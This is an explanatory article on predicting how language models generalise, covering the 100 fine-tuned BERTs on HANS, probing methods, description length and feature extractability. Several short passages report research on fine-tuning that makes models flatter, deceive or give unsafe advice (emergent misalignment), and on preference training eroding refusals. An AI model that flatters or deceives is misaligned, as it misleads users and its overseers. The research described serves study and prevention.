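# Predicting how language models generalise from their representations and training

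## Why test scores do not settle how a model will generalise

A language model assigns probabilities to text, and its generalisation is how it behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. Developers usually check this with a test set of unseen examples similar to the training data. But two models can get the same test score and still behave differently on a kind of input that the test set lacks. Researchers have therefore tried to predict such behaviour from measurements of a model's internals, or from its training data and the course of its training.

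### Inside a language model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. How a model processes them depends on its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers that start out random. In pretraining, developers have the model predict hidden tokens in a large amount of text. In most models, the hidden token is the next one. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the model gave the right tokens little probability. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. Chat assistants usually go through further stages, in which training favours answers that people or automatic checks rate more highly.

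Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers that every layer updates. The list for one token at one layer is its hidden state, often called an "activation" or "internal representation". Attention heads do part of the updating by moving information between tokens. Each head gives the tokens weights that add up to one, then mixes information from them in those proportions. The model computes its output from the hidden states of the last layer.

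Anyone who has the model's files can record the model's hidden states for any input. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from those hidden states.

### One hundred copies of BERT

BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, learned in pretraining to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides of them. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times on the same dataset, MNLI. Each MNLI example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples. Both depend on the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random choices.

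On ordinary MNLI examples not used in training, the copies were almost interchangeable. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two copies agreed on the label for 93.1% of the examples on average. All 100 copies were right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on the same 526.

The copies were then tested on HANS, a dataset that *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced to expose shortcuts. One such shortcut is lexical overlap, which means assuming that a premise implies any hypothesis that uses only the premise's words. It works well on MNLI, where 2,158 training examples fit it and 261 contradict it. Even the 261 do little to train a model out of the shortcut, since 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model can handle those with a second shortcut about negation. HANS covers lexical overlap and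 two narrower versions of it, with 30 sentence templates and 1,000 pairs from each. The shortcut gives the right label for half the templates and the wrong label for the other half.

"The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". When the subject and object were swapped like this, the 100 copies ranged in accuracy from 0% to 66%. The table gives the spread for all five templates in which the shared words mislead. Guessing would score 50%.

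| Template | Premise | Hypothesis (does not follow) | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
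| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Scores varied widely only on the counterexamples to lexical overlap. On the counterexamples to the two narrower shortcuts, nearly every copy did badly (1% to 14% for one, 3% to 24% for the other), and all of them failed on passives. Even the best copies did not master the syntax, as the top score over the five templates together was 55%. But a model that always follows the shortcut scores 0% here, not 50%, so a copy that scores 66% on swaps is departing from the shortcut in a way that a copy at 0% is not. The spread also casts doubt on conclusions from single runs. The original HANS study fine-tuned BERT only once, and its score of 0% on swaps reflected that run's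 seed rather than BERT in general.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that many different settings of the weights fit MNLI about equally well, and that chance determines which one a training run reaches. Later work on the same 100 models supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues grouped the models by how the loss changes between one model's weights and another's, and got essentially the same two groups as when they were split by lexical-overlap score. The difference between the groups could therefore be measured in the weights, although the MNLI scores missed it.

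### Familiar data, unfamiliar data and the rule between them

In-distribution (ID) data are of the same kind as the training data, while out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ from them systematically. For the 100 BERTs, the MNLI examples were ID and the HANS examples were OOD. When several rules fit the training data equally well, a model's generalisation rule is the one its answers follow on OOD inputs.

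Strings of parentheses provide a cleaner case than MNLI, where "the right syntax" is not a single rule. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify such strings as true or false. Under a counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. Under a nesting rule, it is true if no parenthesis closes before its partner has opened. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so the rules gave different answers only on OOD strings such as "))((", which has matching counts but incorrect nesting. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on ID strings. On the OOD strings, 66 models answered exactly as the counting rule would, while 28 agreed with the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Most of the others fell between these two groups.

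### Newer and larger models

BERT is tiny by present standards, and there is some evidence that more scale removes part of the problem. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the token probabilities of models pretrained with different seeds. Larger models diverged early in training and slowly reconverged, while smaller ones never reconverged. However, agreement on token probabilities is weaker than agreement on a rule for unfamiliar inputs. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) trained models on sentence data and found that loss and in-distribution accuracy were steady and similar across seeds, but that for some seeds out-of-distribution accuracy kept rising and falling during training.

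Models with similar test scores can respond differently to further training, as well as to new inputs. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a partly pretrained model with about a billion weights and made six versions that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One version was trained on ordinary web text, for example, and another on text about harmful requests and how to criticise unsafe replies. After identical fine-tuning, the versions scored within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability. All six then went through the same preference training. The web-text version's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety-text version's by 24.0, although the safety-text version had not refused more beforehand.

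The ranking of finished models can also reverse from one dataset to another. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) found this in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* when they varied the wording of individual inputs for many commonly used models.

### What a prediction is about

Any method that aims to predict generalisation better than the test score must specify what it measures, what it predicts from that measurement, and which cases it uses to check the prediction. The measurement may come from hidden states, attention or weights, or from the training data, the loss and the order in which the model learned things. It must not use the behaviour being predicted, so in practice the method either runs the model only on in-distribution (ID) data or does not use the finished model at all.

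Some predictions concern a whole model. Li and colleagues used a model's attention patterns on in-distribution strings to predict whether it would count or check the nesting on out-of-distribution strings. Each model supplies only one data point, so this work requires many models, which has mostly limited it to small ones.

Predictions about a single answer need only one model and many prompts. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a model would answer a given prompt correctly. They trained their predictors on in-distribution prompts with known outcomes, then tested them on altered prompts. In one task, the model judges whether an item's price falls within a range, and the out-of-distribution version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. The swap doesn't change the right answer,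 but changes of this kind lowered the model's accuracy.

The earliest forecasts are made before a planned training run, when the forecaster can inspect the starting model and the data but the trained model does not yet exist. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a type of bad behaviour, such as flattery or deception, and estimates the probability that the fine-tuning would make that behaviour clearly more common. The concern is cases like emergent misalignment, where training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave harmfully in many other situations.

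### Keeping score

When the predicted quantity is a number, such as a model's accuracy on HANS, the usual score is R². It compares the squared errors of the predictions ŷ with the squared errors one would make by always naming the average ȳ of the true values y:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Perfect predictions give 1. Predictions no better than the average give 0, and worse ones give a negative number without a lower limit.

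Sometimes only the order matters, for example when choosing which of twenty models to trust. Rank correlation replaces each value with its rank and measures how well the predicted and true orders match, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). It ignores the distances between values, so if three models score 10%, 20% and 90%, predictions of 1%, 2% and 3% have a perfect rank correlation.

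The common measure for yes-or-no outcomes is AUC-ROC (also written AUROC), the probability that the predictor gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one outcome is rare. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, about 22% of the test cases were positive, so a forecaster that always answers "no" is right about 78% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, measured on a sample with equal numbers of both outcomes, where that forecaster gets 50%.

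AUC-ROC, like rank correlation, ignores the size of the numbers, which can matter. A method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicted that one model would show an unintended behaviour in 23.2% of answers after fine-tuning, and the true figure was 63.4%. Simple checks of the data's wording had predicted 0%, so the method did detect the risk, but its estimate was little more than a third of the true rate. For probabilities, the Brier score reflects such errors. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, but this is easy to beat when positives are rare. With 22% positives, answering 22% every time scores about 0.17. Chen and colleagues' best forecaster scored 0.134.

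### Why the models must be new

All these scores are less informative when computed on the models used to build the predictor. Fitting a line means choosing its slope and intercept to suit those models, and researchers often choose the measurement from many candidates as well. Testing on held-out models, which were not used in either choice, guards against overfitting from both.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on bad advice in one field, such as medicine, and used the rate of bad advice in that field to predict the rate in others. Lines through the results of all five models fitted well, with an R² of at least 0.9 in each of the 14 main comparisons. When the lines were fitted on four models and used to predict the fifth, the median R² stayed at 0.94 for flattery but dropped to 0.67 for unsafe advice, where 7 of 50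 tests gave a negative R², the lowest being −6.81. That figure exaggerates how poor the prediction was. The typical error was 14.3 percentage points, but the left-out model's rates hardly varied, which makes their average very hard to beat. An R² on held-out models is therefore best read alongside the typical error.

How well a predictor does also depends on how much the held-out models differ from those used for fitting. Li and colleagues tried to predict which of their models would check the nesting from the training settings alone: the number of layers, the number of attention heads per layer and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. When they held out models at random, the settings gave an AUC-ROC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for a predictor based on attention patterns. But almost every held-out model then had the same settings as some of the models used for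 fitting. When they held out all the models that shared one combination of depth and weight decay, the score fell to 0.54 for the settings, close to guessing, and to 0.73 for the attention patterns. Much of the drop for the settings comes from the design, since the only setting that varies within such a group is the number of heads, which had no detectable effect on the rule the models learned. But someone comparing two models from the same recipe, such as two of the 100 BERTs, is in the same situation, and the settings can't help them predict how the two will differ.

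A stricter design holds out both models and data. Chen and colleagues fitted their forecaster on 12 weaker models and tested it on the five most capable, with new fine-tuning datasets. It reached an AUC-ROC of 0.80, compared with 0.65 for the best large language model they prompted for a forecast.

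## What probes for semantic knowledge measure

The worst of the 100 BERTs always classified "The doctor visited the lawyer" as implying "The lawyer visited the doctor". Its hidden states may have contained no information about who visited whom, or they may have contained it without the rest of the model using it. A probe can test the first explanation, but other methods are needed to distinguish between the two.

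### How to train and score a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden states contain who did what to whom. Linguists call the task of labelling this semantic role labelling. The researcher needs sentences in which annotators have marked the roles. In "The doctor visited the lawyer", the doctor is the agent and the lawyer is the patient, the one whom the action affects. The researcher runs the sentences through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and records the hidden states of the verb and of one phrase at a chosen layer. Joined end to end, they form a vector h. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies h by a matrix A and adds a vector b, which gives a score for each possible role, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

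p(role | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Training adjusts only A and b so that the marked roles get high probabilities. The probe's score is its accuracy on new sentences. Some researchers instead use a small neural network, which can detect patterns that a linear probe misses.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained such a network on ELMo, a 2018 language model of an older type than transformers. The data had 66 roles and about 599,000 labelled examples. The probe got 91.9% of the roles right from ELMo's first layer above the word vectors. When they replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones, a new probe still scored 84.4%. With the word vectors alone, which carry no information about the rest of the sentence, the score was 81.1%. The words "signed" and "the letter" are enough to guess that the letter is the patient.

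Accuracy therefore mixes what the hidden states contain with what the probe has learned for itself. There are two standard corrections for this.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence. "Doctor" might always have label 17, for example. Such labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only predict them by memorising the label of each word. The correction subtracts the accuracy on this control task:

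selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The main example was using ELMo's representations to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points on the real task may come from its greater capacity to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Accounting for selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

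*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best possible model for the task is a pure memoriser. This form of selectivity checks for one shortcut, and other probes need other controls. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when copied into another run. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the outcomes among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC-ROC for one model and 0.26 for another.

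The problem is worse when a large language model reads the hidden states, as in some newer methods where one model describes another's hidden states in words. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two of these methods on simple facts, such as the currency of a country. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better method was right 64% of the time on average, and the same model given only the original text was also right 64% of the time. High scores on these questions are therefore no evidence that a method has read anything from the hidden states beyond the input text.

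### Description length

Voita and Titov's correction measures how much effort it takes to learn the labels from the hidden states. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits for that label. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9.

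Bob does not have a trained probe, however. In online coding, Alice sends the first block of labels without one, at log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode the next block, and continue to the end. If the first block has t₁ labels and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, the description length is:

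L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | hidden states in block i+1)

This invented example has 16 phrases and two roles, agent and patient. Each probability is the one the probe assigns to a phrase's correct role.

| Labels in block | Labels already sent | Model A: probability | Model A: bits | Model B: probability | Model B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
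| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.6 | 2.95 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| **Total: 16** | | | **3.84** | | **7.54** |

Both probes end up equally accurate, so accuracy would not distinguish the models. But encoding the labels takes about twice as many bits with model B, because its probe needs more examples to find the pattern. Without any probe, the labels would take 16 bits.

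For ELMo, description length separated real labels from random ones better than accuracy did. Probes on the word vectors were more accurate on the random control labels than on real parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%), but the control labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. Semantic role labels took 381 kilobits with the word vectors, 365 with the randomly weighted layer and 212 with the trained layer. The random layer therefore saved only 16 kilobits and the trained one 169, which is better evidence than the accuracies that training gave ELMo information about roles. A second way of computing description length, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's own weights, gave similar results. Researchers have also compared the description lengths of two features in one model to predict which one the model will use after fine-tuning.

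### Information that a model does not use

Even a selective probe with a short description length shows only that the hidden states contain the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on MNLI pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Yet in one type of network, a probe could then tell past from present tense in other sentences with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was almost the same, 82.9%, when the network was trained on an equally large sample of ordinary MNLI pairs.

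Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When the word vectors started out random, the accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and about equal. In another experiment, the inputs were strings of letters and the correct answer depended only on the first letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random, and a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. These networks were small and of a type older than transformers, but they show that training can leave information in a network that the task does not require.

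One form of ablation tests whether a model uses a property by removing it and seeing what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, then deleted the directions the probe relied on from every hidden state. They repeated this with a new probe each time until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common label by more than about one percentage point. They then passed the altered states to the layer that predicts words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

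| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (subject, object and so on) | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
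| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT's word predictions clearly depend on parts of speech, because deleting that information from its hidden states did far more damage than deleting random directions. Information about phrase boundaries was easy to decode, but deleting it did not harm the predictions. Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations among the properties that matter. The evidence for that is weaker, because removing them meant deleting 738 of the hidden states' 768 dimensions, and deleting any 738 ruins the predictions.

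In these runs, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When that word was hidden, as in pretraining, deleting the starts of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and deleting the ends lowered it to 56.2%. Random deletions lowered it by less than half a percentage point. BERT therefore makes some use of phrase boundaries at its last layer when the word is hidden, but not much. Earlier layers may use them more, and the method cannot delete information that only a non-linear probe would find. Similarly, a model may store a fact and still fail to recall it.

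### Program states in a grid world

If probe accuracy rises and falls with a model's ability, it might still help to predict behaviour. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested this with programs that steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. Each command makes the robot move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker or pick one up. Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands and ran each on five random grids. Each training text gave the five starting grids with their final grids, then the program, but none of the states in between. They trained a transformer with 350 million weights from scratch to predict the next token in these texts.

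For the test, the model received starting and final grids from 10,000 new cases and had to write a program that fitted all five pairs. Training went through three phases:

- In the first half, the programs were repetitive and about 10% were correct. Jin and Rinard call this phase "babbling".
- From 50% to 75% of training, the programs became much more varied, while accuracy rose only to 25%. This is "syntax acquisition".
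- In the last quarter, "semantics acquisition", accuracy climbed to 92.4%.

Every 4,000 training steps, Jin and Rinard recorded the model's hidden states as it wrote programs for a robot. They trained probes on these states to predict the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. They scored each probe by the geometric mean of its three accuracies, then regressed the share of correct programs on this score, using data from the second half of training. The R² was 0.904 for a linear probe, 0.886 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.821 for one with two.

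If the hidden states only record the commands so far, a probe might get such scores by working out the robot's state from those commands. To check, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings, and in the other, all five commands got new meanings (for instance, "turn right" moved the robot forward). They reran the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the new robot states from the original hidden states. If the hidden states held only a list of commands, probes should learn the new meanings as easily as the real ones.

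| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The real meanings were easier to read in every case, so the hidden states contained something about the robot's state. But the strongest probe lost only 1.7 points when left and right were swapped. A probe that powerful can evidently compute much of the answer itself, or convert one set of meanings into the other. Jin and Rinard also rule out that the model was recalling states from its training data. Training programs had at least six commands, so no training text showed a grid after only one to five. The strongest probe still read the robot's direction correctly 87% to 89% of the time at those points.

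The regression is weaker evidence than its R² suggests. The second half of the run, which took about 76,000 steps in total, supplies only about ten snapshots, all of the same model. Probe scores and the share of correct programs both rose over that period, and anything else that rose steadily, such as the number of training steps, would also have correlated with the share of correct programs. The R² also measures the fit to those same snapshots, with no held-out models. Early in training, probe scores were sometimes high although the model was useless. At one point it answered every test with nine commands to pick up a marker, and a probe can easily learn what a single program does. Showing that probe scores predict ability would require training many models with different seeds and checking whether the scores rank them correctly by ability.

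### Testing how a model extrapolates

Another approach gives the model a few examples of a new task and looks at how it extends them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call this an inductive bias probe, although it reads no hidden states. The researcher chooses a theory of what matters in the input, which assigns a state φ(x) to every input x. In the board game Othello, x is a list of moves and φ(x) is the resulting board. The researcher then makes many small datasets D in which the label depends only on the state, fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each, and compares the predictions m_D(x) for pairs of new inputs. With yes-or-no labels, there are two measures:

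R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

The first measure is high if inputs with the same state get the same prediction, and the second is high if inputs with different states often get different predictions. A model that gives every input the same answer gets a perfect score on the first measure and the lowest possible score on the second.

In the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in unseen systems with an R² above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, the next position follows from the system's state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and velocities. Using a version of the test for numerical labels, they fine-tuned the model on 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of the state. The model often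 made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of gravity, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r. A program then searched for a formula that matched the model's predictions. On five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, all wrong, including cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). When the predictions came from a simple method that had access to the true states, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

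In Othello, a transformer's top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time, but how it extrapolated depended only loosely on the board. It tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, and knowing which moves are allowed is enough to predict legal ones.

It is less clear that the two measures can predict how well a model will learn a new task. Vafa and colleagues combined them into a ratio, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and report correlations of up to 0.97 with performance on three new Othello tasks, but they don't give the sign. For the task with the strongest correlation, the correlation between the ratio and accuracy is −0.96 when recomputed from their published scores for all ten models, pretrained and not, so models with a higher ratio did worse. Most of this correlation comes from one recurrent network without pretraining, which had an extreme ratio and poor accuracy.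 The transformers show the same problem, since the one without pretraining had the higher ratio but was less accurate. After training to judge which colour had more pieces, it was right 75% of the time, against 96% for the pretrained one.

The planet result also depends on how the model receives its data. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) note that Vafa and colleagues had represented each coordinate with one of 7,000 separate tokens, so the model had to learn from scratch which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training and varied the number of past positions given to the model. With two positions, a linear probe could decode the gravitational force from the hidden states with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, while the R² for the shape of the planet's elliptical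 orbit reached 0.998. Liu and colleagues conclude that the first model computes forces and the second fits ellipses. Their evidence is again what linear probes can decode, and they only speculate that the force-based model would cope better with unfamiliar situations. Still, a probe decoded force with an R² of 0.9 from a model that apparently relies on ellipses, so a high probe score for a quantity may not mean that the model relies on it.

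### Probes on new data

A probe is a trained classifier, so it too may follow the wrong rule on OOD inputs. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to separate true statements from false ones fail on variations as simple as negation. Marks and Tegmark suggested that such probes may detect something that merely accompanies truth in their training data, much as BERT relied on shared words. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes similar trouble with long texts and multi-turn conversations.

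Other probes generalise better. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes that identify which person or thing in a text goes with which obligation, and used them to detect when a model had mixed these up. In all six models, the probes detected such errors better than the model's own confidence did, without retraining, when the text had new vocabulary, different filler or more competing information. However, each test changed only one of these, and elsewhere in the experiments the probe for OLMoE-1B-7B did worse than that model's confidence.

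When a probe fails on new data, the model may still contain the information the probe was trained to detect. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found this for probes that predict whether an answer is correct. They got worse on unfamiliar datasets, but linear probes trained on those datasets worked well, because the relation between the hidden states and correctness had changed. Retraining a probe, however, requires labelled examples of the same data on which researchers wanted to predict the model's behaviour.

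## Which features fine-tuning picks up

Tenney and colleagues found in 2019 that probes could identify who did what to whom from BERT's representations with more than 90% accuracy. Yet many BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI still rely on lexical overlap, although some training pairs contradict this shortcut. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why fine-tuning would favour the weaker feature when the model can detect both. They concluded that which feature the model uses depends on how easily it learns to detect each one and how often the training data contradict the shortcut.

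### Four kinds of example

Lovering and colleagues study yes-or-no tasks with two competing features. The label is "yes" exactly when the target feature t is present. The spurious feature s usually accompanies t in the training data but does not determine the label.

In one task, the model judges whether sentences containing "ever" are grammatical. "Ever" needs a suitable context, such as a negation that governs it, and this is the target feature. The spurious feature is merely that the sentence contains "no" or "not". Every sentence then belongs to one of four groups:

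| Group | Target feature | Spurious feature | Example | Grammatical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | present | present | No student who was wrong ever resigned. | Yes |
| neither | absent | absent | The student who was wrong ever resigned. | No |
| s-only | absent | present | The student who was not wrong ever resigned. | No |
| t-only | present | absent | Few students who were wrong ever resigned. | Yes |

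The last sentence is an added illustration. Such sentences are hard to generate automatically, and the language experiments used none.

If the training data contain only the "both" and "neither" groups, the two features predict the labels equally well. The s-only examples are the counter-evidence, because a model that follows the shortcut gets them wrong. The amount of counter-evidence in a training set D is the s-only rate:

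s-only rate = number of s-only examples in D / number of examples in D

For lexical overlap in MNLI, which has roughly 430,000 pairs, the rate is about 0.06%. The share of s-only test examples that a fine-tuned model gets wrong then shows how far it relies on the shortcut.

The same group of examples is useful for checking finished models. *UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers using training examples where a suspected cue appears with a label other than its usual one. If the classifier predicts the usual label significantly more often on these examples than on examples without the cue, the cue is probably a shortcut.

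### Relative extractability

To predict a model's choice before fine-tuning, Lovering and colleagues compare the description lengths of the two features:

relative extractability = MDL(s) / MDL(t)

A ratio above 1 means the target feature is easier to learn than the spurious one. The higher the ratio, the less counter-evidence the model should need before it adopts the target feature.

MDL(s) comes from training the model to distinguish s-only from "neither" examples, which differ in the spurious feature but not in the target. In the language experiments, MDL(t) comes from training it to distinguish s-only from "both" examples, which differ only in the target. Both measurements use online coding but, unlike ordinary probing, let all of the model's weights change. The ratio therefore comes from training the whole model on one feature at a time.

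The method applies only when a researcher already suspects a particular shortcut and has examples that separate it from the target. The researcher could also use those examples to test the finished model directly, so the ratio is more useful for deciding in advance how many counterexamples to put into the training data.

### A test with number sequences

The first experiment used sequences of ten numbers and a small LSTM, a type of network older than transformers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2, while the target feature varied in difficulty. Description lengths are in kilobits.

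| Task | Target feature | MDL(s) | MDL(t) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains-1 | The number 1 occurs | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| prefix-dupl | The first two numbers are the same | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| adj-dupl | Two neighbouring numbers are the same | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| first-last | The first and last numbers are the same | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.001 |

Each training set had 200,000 sequences, at first split evenly between the "both" and "neither" groups. Lovering and colleagues then replaced between 0% and 50% of them with s-only examples. In "contains-1", 200 counterexamples (0.1%) were enough for the network to make no errors on any of the four groups. In "first-last", it kept relying on the number 2 even when a large share of the training data contradicted that rule.

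The ratios somewhat exaggerate the differences. Sending 200,000 yes-or-no labels without any classifier takes only 200 kilobits, about half the figure for "first-last". That figure is higher because classifiers trained on the small early blocks overfitted and then gave wrong labels high probabilities. Still, the order of the tasks matches how much counter-evidence the network needed.

### Twenty pairs of linguistic features

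The main experiment fine-tuned the pretrained transformers BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2 to judge whether sentences were grammatical. The target features came from three grammatical rules, which covered subject-verb agreement, the use of words such as "ever", and missing objects, as in "I know what you recognized" (correct) and "I know that you recognized" (incorrect). Shortcuts included sentence length, particular words, verb tense and whether a noun was singular. Combining the rules with the shortcuts gave 20 pairs of features.

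Training sets started with 2,000 sentences, and s-only rates again ranged from 0% to 50%. For each pair, Lovering and colleagues recorded the lowest rate at which the model had an F-score above 0.99 on the test set. The F-score combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases found, and 1 is perfect. They then computed the rank correlation between this minimum rate and the description lengths:

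| Model | Ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t) | MDL(s) alone | MDL(t) alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

The hypothesis predicts the negative correlations with the ratio, since an easier target should need less counter-evidence. For pairs with high ratios, the models used the target feature even when the training data contained no counter-evidence. BERT and T5 learned all 20 target features almost perfectly when they had to detect the target alone, so a low ratio did not mean that a model was unable to learn the target.

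The ratio predicts clearly better than the difficulty of the shortcut alone for T5, but only slightly better for RoBERTa and GPT-2. A different measure of extractability, the area under the training loss curve, gave correlations between −0.56 and −0.81 for the four models, so the result does not depend entirely on description length.

These correlations rank pairs of features within one model, but they do not predict how much counter-evidence a new pair will need. T5, for example, needed more counter-evidence than the other models, perhaps because it had to use a simple classifier on top instead of answering in text as it did in pretraining. The experiments also used only seven s-only rates, so the minimum rate is a coarse measure.

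The ratio also can't explain why some of the 100 BERTs rely on the shortcut more than others, because each feature had the same initial extractability and the same counter-evidence in all of them. It may help explain why BERTs fine-tuned on MNLI tend towards the shortcut.

### Does the pattern hold for reinforcement learning?

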